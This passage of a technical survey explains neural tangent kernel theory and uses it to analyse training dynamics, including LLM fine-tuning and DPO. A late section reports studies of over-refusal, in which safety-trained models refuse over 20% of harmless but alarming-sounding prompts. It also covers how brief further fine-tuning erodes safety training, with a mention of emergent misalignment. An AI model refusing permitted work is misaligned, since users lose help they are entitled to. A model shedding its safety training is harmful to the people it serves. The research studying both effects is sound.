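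- The last-layer weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's average.
- The network picks the class whose average is nearest to the input's features.

Collapse gives the last layer's part of the tangent kernel a block structure. That part is the inner product of the two inputs' features. After collapse, if the features average to zero overall, it equals a positive number q for inputs of the same class and −q/(K − 1) for inputs of different classes.

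Seleznova and colleagues studied the opposite direction, whether a block-structured kernel leads to collapse. They assumed the three-value structure for the tangent kernel and a similar kernel computed from the features, and derived equations for the features and the last-layer weights under squared error. Differences between examples of the same class shrink in the directions that affect the logits, at a rate proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the feature kernel. The other parts of collapse depend partly on a combination of the weights and features that stays constant throughout training, much as a² − b² does in the two-weight network f = ab. If this constant and the overall average of the features are both zero, the network collapses. Otherwise the kernel can align with the labels without the network collapsing.

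Seleznova and colleagues trained ResNet20, VGG networks with 11 or 16 layers and a 40-layer DenseNet on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, each with three kinds of initialization and a wide range of learning rates. Most networks with high test accuracy collapsed, but some reached comparable accuracy without collapsing, and their weights and features were not balanced as the theory requires. The experiments used momentum and weight decay, which the equations leave out, so they support the pattern more than the exact theorem. Seleznova and colleagues also acknowledge that real kernel values vary a lot within each block.

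### What a fixed kernel costs in accuracy

Chizat and colleagues' lazy networks had failed to fit their training data. Vyas and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, measuring how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. In all three models below, test error falls roughly as N^(−b), where N is the number of training examples. The models share the convolutional architecture and the dog-or-horse task described above, and all use squared error and the NTK parameterization.

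| Model | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| kernel of an infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| empirical kernel at initialization | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

A gap in the exponent means the network's advantage grows with the dataset, which a comparison at a single dataset size would not show. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, so they also beat the infinite-width kernel. Changing the optimizer or training to convergence did not close the gap, though a learning rate ten times lower reduced the network's exponent to 0.262.

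With 4,000 training examples, widening the network first lowered its test error and then raised it toward the infinite-width kernel's error. The effect was stronger in a five-layer convolutional network with up to 4,096 channels, which Vyas and colleagues trained to tell odd digits from even ones in 1,000 photographs of house numbers.

A network's final kernel, the one it has at the end of training, gives much more accurate predictions than its starting kernel. Vyas and colleagues fitted a predictor with the final kernel on the same number of examples that the network had trained on, and it was about as accurate as the network. But when a final kernel from one dataset size is fitted to more data, its accuracy improves more slowly than the network's. The final kernels from training on 16,000 and 64,000 examples had exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097 when fitted to other amounts of data. The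 64,000-example kernel was more accurate than the 16,000-example one, so the kernel itself improves with more training data.

*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) reports a similar result outside classification, for a network that predicts a critical temperature for materials. The network's error was 2.11 kelvin, compared with 2.24 for kernel regression with the trained kernel and 21.7 with the kernel at initialization. The trained kernel therefore summarizes the network well, though computing it requires training the network first.

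Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, tested the theory's predictions about architecture. Adding a layer to a network and updating the infinite-width kernel to match did not change the network's prediction error and the kernel's in the same way. A kernel describing only the untrained random network also gave almost the same errors as the tangent kernel, which is surprising if the tangent kernel captures what training does.

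How closely a network approaches its kernel limit also depends on its architecture. Transformers, the networks behind language models, use *attention*, in which each position in a text takes a weighted combination of information from other positions. In *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) studied a simplified form of attention without the exponential that makes the usual form hard to analyse. They found that even this form does not approach its kernel limit at practical widths. When they tampered with the training data, estimates of how much each training example influenced the predictions shifted two to nine times more than in ReLU networks. Such estimates often assume a nearly fixed kernel, so they may be less reliable for transformers.

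### Feature learning and other infinite-width limits

The fixed-kernel theory leaves out what researchers usually call *feature learning*. In the kernel regime, the hidden units barely change during training, so the network can only reweight the features its random initialization provided. In a network of ordinary width, the hidden units learn to respond to patterns that help with the task, and the kernel changes because it depends on those units.

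Whether an infinitely wide network learns features depends on how its weights and learning rates scale with width. If the output is divided by the width m instead of √m, as in the networks that Chizat and Bach studied, the hidden units still change during training however wide the network is. This requires the learning rate to grow in proportion to m, to make up for the smaller gradients.

Yang and Hu turned this into a general classification in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), covering parameterizations that multiply the weights, their starting sizes and the learning rate by powers of the width. They proved that, if training is stable and the outputs change at all, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The NTK parameterization leads to a fixed kernel, and so does the standard one with a learning rate small enough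 for stability. Their *maximal update parameterization* lets every layer change as much as possible without making training unstable.

They tested this limit on Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it, and on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, where the network must recognize new characters from a few examples. The limit did better than both the fixed-kernel limits and networks of finite width. Both tasks depend on learned features, which makes them suitable for the comparison. In a fixed-kernel limit, the word vectors would stay essentially random.

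*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the usual terminology. It argues that features in a lazy infinite-width network can be defined so that they evolve during training and capture correlations between inputs, even though each hidden unit stays near its starting value. The dispute is partly about what counts as a feature, and the kernel itself still does not change.

In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) measured how feature learning on standard vision tasks fades as networks get wider. The largest width that still supported it was less than a tenth of a typical large language model's. This doesn't imply that language models are in the kernel regime, because they train on far more data, and Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linearization grows with dataset size.

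Whether a network stays close to its kernel limit also depends on its depth. Seleznova's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Analyzing Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, studies fully connected networks whose depth and width grow together. The kernel's behavior depends on the scale of the random weights, which determines the network's phase. In the *ordered* phase, signals from different inputs become more alike from layer to layer, and in the *chaotic* phase they become less alike. The kernel's random variation at initialization grows exponentially with depth in the chaotic phase and on the boundary between the two phases, where practitioners often try to start training. The kernel of a deep network can stay constant during training only in the ordered phase. A network with a few thousand units per layer may therefore be close to its kernel limit with three layers and far from it with a hundred.

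### What large learning rates do to the kernel

The two-weight network f = ab shows how a large step size can change the kernel, a² + b². Suppose the loss is f²/2 and training starts at a = 2 and b = 0.1, where the output is 0.2 and the kernel is 4.01. With step size η = 0.6, gradient descent is stable only while the kernel is below 2/η = 3.33, so the output flips sign at each step and grows in magnitude: 0.20, −0.28, 0.38, −0.49, 0.57. The oscillation also shrinks the larger weight, a. After five steps the kernel has fallen to 3.14, which is below the limit, so the oscillation dies away. Training ends with a kernel of about 2.4, whereas gradient flow from the same start would end at 3.99.

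In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the *sharpness*, the largest eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix of the training loss, during full-batch gradient descent. Their basic example was a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error in some runs and cross-entropy in others. The sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered there, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. Sharpness rose less in wider networks, as the kernel theory suggests. But in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to follow gradient flow, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

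Under squared error, the sharpness is close to the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, so the step size η limits how large the kernel can become. Cross-entropy loosens this limit because the sharpness is then approximately the largest eigenvalue of ΘA, the kernel matrix multiplied by the softmax Jacobians, and A shrinks as the classifier becomes confident. For two classes, the largest kernel eigenvalue can reach 8/η before training becomes unstable if every example has p = 0.5, and about 200/η if every example has p = 0.99. Cohen and colleagues observed that late in training with cross-entropy, the sharpness fell while the largest eigenvalue of the kernel kept rising.

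Large learning rates also change the kernel's direction. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a network with hidden layers of 128, 128 and 64 units on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, with squared error. At higher learning rates, the kernel ended up more aligned with the labels, even though every run stopped at about the same training loss. Most of the gain came while the sharpness was falling:

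| Training steps | Sharpness | Change in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 72–75 | falling | +0.009 |
| 75–96 | rising | +0.007 |
| 96–102 | falling | +0.029 |
| 102–117 | rising | −0.021 |
| 117–120 | falling | +0.019 |

Higher learning rates also increased the alignment in a small vision transformer, VGG-11, ResNet-20 and BERT-small, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The same effect occurred with small random batches, although the sharpness then doesn't rise and fall in clear cycles.

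Jiang and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network. After a short time, its vector of training outputs has the form cv, where c is a number and v is a vector with one entry per example, and its kernel matrix is

c² XᵀX + vvᵀ

where X holds the inputs as columns. Once the network fits its targets y, v equals y/c, so the second term is yyᵀ/c² and is perfectly aligned with the targets. Suppose there are two examples with targets (1, 1), and XᵀX has 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With c² = 2, the largest kernel eigenvalue is 8.54 and the alignment is 0.68. With c² = 1, they are 5.30 and 0.81, although the network's outputs on the training set are identical. Large steps push the network toward solutions with a smaller c, which lowers the sharpness and raises the alignment together. The vision experiments all used squared error, so they do not settle what happens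 late in cross-entropy training, when the sharpness falls for a different reason.

### An exact analysis of cross-entropy with a changing kernel

Few results describe the whole path of cross-entropy training when the kernel changes. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analyses one of the simplest models whose kernel changes. Each training example has its own feature vector h, which training can change freely, and the logits are Wh, where W holds the last-layer weights. This is a two-layer linear network whose inputs are one-hot codes for the training examples. Its kernel changes because the gradient for W depends on the features and the gradient for the features depends on W.

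Under squared error, researchers had already solved such models by choosing starting weights for which the matrix of logits and the matrix of targets have the same singular vectors. Those vectors then stay fixed, and only the singular values change, each along its own S-shaped curve. Softmax normally breaks this method, because applying it to a matrix changes the singular vectors. Garrod and colleagues found an exception. Take four classes with one example each, and arrange the logits like this:

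| | example 1 | example 2 | example 3 | example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit 1 | g₀ | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ |
| logit 2 | g₁ | g₀ | g₃ | g₂ |
| logit 3 | g₂ | g₃ | g₀ | g₁ |
| logit 4 | g₃ | g₂ | g₁ | g₀ |

Each column contains the same four numbers in a different order. Reordering the inputs to softmax reorders its outputs in the same way, so the columns of probabilities also share one set of four numbers. All matrices with this pattern have the same eigenvectors, which are the columns of a *Hadamard matrix*, a matrix of 1s and −1s with perpendicular columns. If training starts with this pattern, the pattern persists, and the problem reduces to equations for K − 1 singular values. The construction requires the number of classes to be a power of two.

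With two classes, the reduced equation for the logit f is

df/dt = 2f/(1 + eᶠ)

after rescaling time. The fixed-kernel equation for one example was df/dt = k/(1 + eᶠ). The constant k has become 2f, so the strength of the kernel grows in proportion to the logit.

With four classes, there are three singular values, a₁, a₂ and a₃. The correct logit exceeds the other three by 2(a₁ + a₃), 2(a₂ + a₃) and 2(a₁ + a₂). Training the logits directly, without the factorization into W and h, corresponds to a fixed kernel. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are 1 and a₃ is only 0.01:

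| | Growth rate, fixed kernel | Growth rate, changing kernel |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ and a₂ | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| a₃ | 0.413 | 0.004 |

With a fixed kernel, the smallest value catches up quickly, because increasing it raises the two smallest margins. In the two-layer model, each value's growth rate is also multiplied by the value itself, so a small value grows very slowly at first. It still grows faster than the others in percentage terms, but all rates shrink exponentially as the logits grow. The network can therefore stay near an unbalanced solution for an extremely long time.

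Garrod and colleagues prove that if every singular value starts positive, the values eventually become equal in proportion, which is exactly the neural collapse arrangement. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, and shows that the divergence from equal proportions to the current ones always decreases. More familiar measures, such as squared distance, can increase. With eight classes and singular values that start at 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, the squared distance from equal proportions fell briefly and then rose for the rest of the simulation. With two or four classes it always falls, so this behaviour cannot appear in studies of two-class problems.

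Practitioners rarely see such detours. The analysis suggests this is because, when all the weights start small and random, the early steps already push the logits close to the collapsed arrangement, especially in wide networks. In simulations with four classes, small random starting weights and the Hadamard starting weights both led to collapse. The version of *Diagonalizing the Softmax* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning proves convergence only for the Hadamard weights and describes the match with small random ones as qualitative. The model also has no test inputs, because each training example has its own features. It can explain how a flexible classifier arranges its training data under cross-entropy, but not how well the classifier handles new data.

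## Using the measured kernel to explain fine-tuning

Because the one-step formula uses the kernel of the current weights, it still applies to networks whose kernel changes a lot during training. It can explain why training on one example changed the prediction on another, but it cannot predict a whole training run in advance. Researchers have used it to explain such changes in image classifiers and, later, in language models.

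### The path of a single training example

Ren and colleagues (2022) tracked the predicted probabilities for individual examples during training. On a toy problem with three classes, the prediction for an easy example moved straight to its one-hot label. For an example with an unlucky or wrong label, the prediction followed what they call a zig-zag path, moving first toward the true class probabilities and then to the label.

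The kernel formula explains why the prediction for a mislabelled example can move toward the correct class early in training and toward the wrong label later. In each epoch, an example's prediction changes through one update on its own label and N − 1 updates on other examples, and the similar ones have the most effect. Suppose an image of class 1 is wrongly labelled class 2, and four similar images have the correct label. The image's kernel value is 1 with itself and 0.5 with each of the others. With two classes and every probability at 0.5, the image's own label lowers its class 1 logit by 0.5, while the four similar images raise it by 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, so the prediction moves toward the correct class. Later, suppose the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 for the similar images and 0.8 for the mislabelled one. The similar images now raise the logit by only 4 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.02,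 while the image's own label lowers it by 0.8, so the prediction moves toward the wrong label.

Real networks show the same pattern less clearly. Ren and colleagues trained a ResNet18 (an 18-layer residual network) on CIFAR-10, and the prediction for a hard example varied so much from batch to batch that they could see the zig-zag only in a moving average. They then gave 1,000 of the 50,000 training images wrong labels and measured how often the network's top prediction for these images was the correct class. The rate began at about 10%, which is chance. When early stopping would have ended training, it was about 70%, and over 80% for the moving average. By epoch 400 the network had memorized the wrong labels and no longer predicted the correct class for any of these images.

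This suggested a way to get better training targets. Ren and colleagues argue that a good target is close to the true class probabilities. On the toy problem, the distance between the two had a rank correlation of −0.93 with test accuracy. Their method, Filter-KD, keeps a moving average of a teacher network's predictions for every training example and trains a student on those averages. The usual alternative is to copy the teacher's predictions at the moment it stops. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, the test accuracies were:

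| Training labels flipped | One-hot labels | Early-stopped teacher | Filter-KD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.95% | 58.61% | 59.32% |
| 5% | 53.02% | 53.53% | 56.43% |
| 10% | 52.02% | 52.99% | 55.51% |
| 20% | 30.52% | 36.55% | 40.81% |

The advantage grows with the number of wrong labels, as the explanation predicts, but in experiments on CIFAR it shrank at very high noise, where the neighbours' labels become unreliable too. With clean labels, a ResNet18 that learned from another ResNet18 improved only from 95.34% to 95.63%. Ren and colleagues accept that the averaged targets may also help for other reasons, especially when the labels are clean. The method has to store K numbers for every training example, which is a problem for large datasets.

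### A language model as a classifier

A language model outputs one logit for every entry in its vocabulary, a fixed list of words and word fragments called *tokens*. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token, so each prediction is a classification problem with K equal to the vocabulary size, often more than 50,000.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. The loss is the cross-entropy summed over the tokens of the answer. At each position the model reads the given answer's earlier tokens, not its own guesses, so an answer of L tokens amounts to L training examples. Let x_l be the prompt followed by the first l − 1 tokens of the training answer, and let x′_m be the same thing for position m of some other answer. After one step, the log-probabilities at x′_m change by

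Δ log p(x′_m) ≈ η (I − 1p(x′_m)ᵀ) Σ_l Θ̂(x′_m, x_l) r_l

This is the earlier formula with a sum over positions. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used it to study how learning one answer changes the probability the model assigns to others.

They fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. The training sets held 5,000 examples from either Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, two datasets in which each prompt has a preferred answer and a less preferred one. For 500 prompts they tracked the log-probability of 14 kinds of answer. During supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, the probabilities moved as follows:

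| Answer to a training prompt | Its probability during training |
|---|---|
| the preferred answer | rose throughout |
| the less preferred answer, rephrasings, an unrelated English sentence | rose slightly, then fell |
| the preferred answer with its words in random order | fell throughout |
| the preferred answer to a different training prompt | rose throughout, but more slowly |

Ren and Sutherland explain the curves with two opposing effects. Training on an answer also raises the probability of similar answers through the kernel, but this effect weakens as the prediction errors shrink. Probabilities must sum to one, so the trained answer's growing probability pushes all the others down. Scrambled text has a small kernel value with normal text, so it gets almost no increase through the kernel, and its probability falls from the start.

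The last row may explain one kind of hallucination. If training raises the probability of answering question A with the answer to question B, the model might use phrases or facts from B when answering A. However, the experiment measured the probability of such answers, not how often the models gave them.

The kernel's measure of similarity can also differ from a human reader's judgment. ChatGPT's answers strongly influenced one another regardless of topic, perhaps because they often use the same phrases. Rephrasings that kept an answer's format but changed its meaning usually had higher probability than those that kept its meaning but changed its format.

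### What happens when training pushes an answer down

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Let g be how much the gap between their log-probabilities has grown compared with a reference copy of the model. The loss is log(1 + exp(−bg)), where b is a positive constant. Its gradient combines an ordinary supervised step toward the preferred answer with a reversed step on the rejected one, both multiplied by b/(1 + exp(bg)). With b = 1, this factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.018 once g reaches 4, so pairs that the model already separates produce smaller updates.

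Several groups noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answer as well as the rejected one. This is partly because, when the two answers share most of their wording, the kernel between them is large, and the downward push on the rejected answer largely cancels the upward push on the preferred one. But Ren and Sutherland found that the probability of every kind of answer they tracked fell during DPO, including unrelated ones, and they looked for where the probability had gone.

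Their explanation, the *squeezing effect*, follows from softmax. Reversing a step on token y changes the logits in proportion to p − y, with y here the one-hot target. The rejected token's logit falls, and every other logit rises by an amount proportional to its own probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most. If the kernel block is a multiple of the identity, the one-step formula shows that another token j gains probability only if

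p_j + p_y > p₁² + … + p_K²

where p_y is the probability of the rejected token. If all tokens are equally likely, the condition holds for every one of them. If the model is confident, the right-hand side is large, and when the rejected token was already unlikely, p_y adds almost nothing to the left. Only the top token may then pass.

Take four tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, for which the sum of squares is 0.54. The table shows the exact result of one reversed step with η times the kernel value equal to 1:

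| Before | After pushing down the 0.01 token | After pushing down the 0.70 token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

In the middle column, the rejected token loses only 0.008 in probability, but the top token gains 0.103, nearly all of it from the two tokens that training did not target. In the last column, the rejected token's probability spreads over all the others.

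Ren and Sutherland prove that, when only a model's last layer trains, the probability of the rejected class always falls and that of the most likely remaining class always rises. To look for this effect in language models, they took the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer and added up the log-probabilities. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO, a bigger gain than supervised fine-tuning gave the preferred answer itself (−130 to −90). The effect was stronger when the model had more supervised fine-tuning before DPO, because that makes its predictions more concentrated. If training keeps raising the probability of a model's most likely tokens, the model may start to repeat phrases, which could explain a known failure of heavily tuned models.

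The explanation also suggests why DPO tends to work better when the rejected answers come from the model itself. Such answers already have a fair probability, so the situation resembles the last column of the table. Ren and Sutherland tested a simple remedy. They included the rejected answers in the supervised stage, which raises their probability before DPO pushes it down. On Qwen1.5-1.8B with Anthropic-HH, two AI judges compared the resulting answers with those of the standard pipeline on up to 1,000 test prompts:

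| Epochs of DPO | Wins according to GPT-3.5 Turbo | Wins according to Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The modified model starts out slightly worse, as expected after training on inferior answers, and then overtakes the standard one. The judges' estimates of the gain differ by up to 14 points, and the comparison covers one small model.

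Other researchers have found similar behaviour. *3D-Properties*, presented at the same 2025 conference, reports that DPO sharply lowers the likelihood of rejected answers and disperses unseen ones, in a toy model and in tests of mathematics and instruction following. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the decomposition to models that read images and text, and attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates from the preferred ones. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to prediction errors that grow quickly in the directions where the loss curves most. Its remedy, computing the gradient at slightly shifted output-layer weights, improved DPO on Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT.

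Ren's thesis describes the method as a force analysis, in which the prediction error is the force and the kernel and softmax shape it. It extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and rewards determine which ones to reinforce. For GRPO, the analysis works token by token, using influence scores to find the tokens in a wrong answer that training should not penalize.

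### Safety, over-refusal and forgetting

Three later studies use the decomposition to explain side effects of fine-tuning.

#### Why safety training wears off

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask why a little further training can undo a model's safety training. They follow the probability q that the model gives an acceptable answer, and split the prediction error y − p into its two terms. The target y gives a "driving force" and the current prediction −p gives a "rebound force". For one-token answers and an identity kernel, the rebound force is

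−q C₊ + (1 − q) C₋

where C₊ is the sum of squared probabilities within the acceptable answers, after scaling them to sum to one, and C₋ is the same for the unacceptable ones. Take q = 0.9 and unacceptable answers spread evenly over ten tokens, so that C₋ = 0.1. If the model always refuses with the same token, C₊ is 1 and the force is −0.89. If it has ten equally likely acceptable tokens, C₊ is 0.1 and the force is −0.08. Narrow safety training should therefore be easier to reverse.

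They tested this on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Models that had learned from more uniform safety data lost their safety faster under later training, even when the later data was unrelated to safety. The experiments on sentiment and on *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on bad answers causes broad misbehaviour, also included Qwen3-8B. In these experiments, as in the safety tests, brief retraining reversed the earlier training. Models that had received more of the original training also relearned it faster, even when they started from matching scores.

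The experiments agree with the theory but don't measure its forces, because Huang and colleagues say measuring them is infeasible at this scale. The name "rebound" is slightly misleading because the formula has no term for the model's earlier state, and the two forces cancel whenever the training targets match the current predictions.

#### Why safe models refuse harmless requests

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) estimated the kernel. Lu, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights and Llama3-8B on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but all three also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The kernel between 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless prompts that sound dangerous was large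 from the start of safety training and stayed fairly stable, so learning to refuse the harmful prompts also made the models refuse more of the harmless ones.

Before safety training, their remedy trains the earlier layers to represent the two kinds of prompt differently, which lowers an upper bound on the kernel between them. This reduced unnecessary refusals on several benchmarks while the models kept most of their safety. The remedy's 250 alarming prompts came from one of these benchmarks, XSTest, so the results on the others are better evidence.

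#### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, taught Qwen2.5-VL models, which read images and text, to solve nine-piece jigsaw puzzles. The models could not solve any at the start. For the 7-billion-weight model, the table gives puzzle accuracy and scores on two older skills, locating a described object in an image (RefCOCO) and answering questions about scanned documents (DocVQA):

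| Training | Steps | Puzzles | RefCOCO | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0% | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| reinforcement learning | 27,360 | 75% | 89.4 | 94.4 |
| supervised, answers only | 400 | 80% | 32.9 | 67.1 |
| supervised, with reasoning written by GPT-4o | 4,100 | 78% | 52.5 | 92.1 |
| supervised, on correct outputs from the reinforcement run | 3,000 | 81% | 81.4 | 93.5 |

The last row suggests that the training data matter more than the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues found that the kernel between the puzzle data and the older tasks was much larger for bare answers than for answers with reasoning. They also point out that the model already gives moderate probability to its own outputs, so reinforcing them disturbs the model less. The reinforcement runs used a learning rate ten times lower than the supervised default, which could account for part of the gap between the two methods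 but does not explain the large differences among the supervised runs.

### Does relative influence stay stable?

For these explanations, Ren and Sutherland assume only that a training example's relative influence on other inputs stays roughly the same during training. This is weaker than assuming a fixed kernel, because it would still hold if every kernel value doubled.

They tested this directly on MNIST by training a small convolutional network for 1,000 epochs and computing the kernel among 200 images, 20 for each digit. The size of the blocks changed a lot even after the first 30 epochs, but the ranking of digits by how strongly they influenced one another was mostly stable. Pairs such as 4 and 9 stayed close throughout.

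For language models the evidence is less direct. Ren and Sutherland divided the squared size of the observed change in log-probabilities by the squared sizes of the softmax factor and the prediction error. The result is a lower bound on η² times the squared size of the kernel, and it stayed fairly stable in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. But the kernel can change even if this bound is stable. The calculation also relies on the decomposition being accurate, so it cannot test that accuracy.

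Lu and colleagues provide more direct evidence, but they used only 75 prompts, examined only the first token of each answer, and approximated the kernel. Huang and colleagues adopt Ren and Sutherland's assumption but warn that it may not hold for industrial-scale training.

Measuring only a block's size also discards its direction. The blocks 0.5 I and −0.5 I have the same size, but the first raises a test input's logit for the trained token and the second lowers it. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider direction as well as size. Ren and Sutherland also track the average change in log-probability, which is positive for a rise and negative for a fall.

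### Finite steps and Adam

The decomposition ignores a term of order η². Ren and Sutherland used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which keeps the error of a single step small. But ten epochs on 5,000 examples in batches of four take 12,500 steps, over which the errors can accumulate, as Bell and colleagues found for small classifiers. A direct test would use the measured kernel to predict the change after a step and compare it with the actual change. Ren and Sutherland instead compared the direction and ordering of the changes across kinds of answer, which a moderate error would not change.

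A more serious complication is that practitioners usually fine-tune language models with Adam or a close relative. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, and this can change which inputs a training example affects most. Suppose a model has two weights, and a training example's gradient is (10, 1). Input A has gradient (1, 0) and input B has gradient (0, 2). Their kernel values with the example are 10 and 2, so plain gradient descent changes A five times as much as B. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, so B changes twice as much as A.

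The same scaling weakens the argument that an example's influence fades as its prediction error shrinks. If every gradient becomes ten times smaller, Adam soon takes steps of about the original size. The overall size of the errors in a batch therefore matters much less, though their relative sizes still matter. The reweighted kernel accounts for this scaling, but computing it requires the optimizer's saved state as well as the model's weights.

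### The size of a kernel over a vocabulary

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the kernel block for one pair of positions has 2.5 billion entries, which take 10 gigabytes in single precision. Two answers of 100 tokens have 10,000 pairs of positions, so their kernel would take 100 terabytes. Computing the kernel directly would take even more memory, because the gradients of all 50,000 logits at one position take 360 terabytes for a model with 1.8 billion weights.

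Often nobody needs the whole block. The one-step formula uses only the product

Θ̂(x, xᵢ) rᵢ = J(x) (J(xᵢ)ᵀ rᵢ)

The part in brackets is minus the gradient of the loss, which one ordinary backward pass computes. Multiplying it by J(x) takes one *forward-mode* pass, which computes how the logits at x respond when the weights move in a given direction. These two passes give the first-order change in all 50,000 logits without storing any part of the kernel.

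*Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022) uses such products to compute exact kernels. Applying the product to each of K unit vectors gives the whole block without storing all the gradients, but it takes K rounds of passes. The paper's other method uses the structure of the layers. The gradient for a weight matrix that acts once is an outer product of two vectors, and the inner product of two outer products equals the product of two inner products of vectors. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two inner products of length 4,096 replace one of length about 16.8 million. A language model applies each matrix at every position in the text, so its gradients are sums of outer products and the saving is smaller.

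Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland's shortcut, which replaces each block with a single number, would cut the storage by a factor of 2.5 billion here. But it assumes a class-diagonal kernel, which is doubtful for a language model because tokens with related meanings tend to have similar output weights. The shortcut's guarantee also does not cover trained models, and fine-tuning starts from a trained model.

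For a question about whole answers, one number can be enough. After a supervised step on answer y to prompt x, the log-probability of answer y′ to prompt x′ changes by approximately

η ∇log p(y′ | x′) · ∇log p(y | x)

which takes only two backward passes and includes every token of both answers. A method called TracIn, which Ren and Sutherland cite, uses inner products of this kind to estimate the influence of training examples, and other researchers have applied it to choose data for fine-tuning. The single number does not show which tokens changed, and it cannot reveal a shift toward the model's most likely tokens unless someone thinks to measure an answer made of them.
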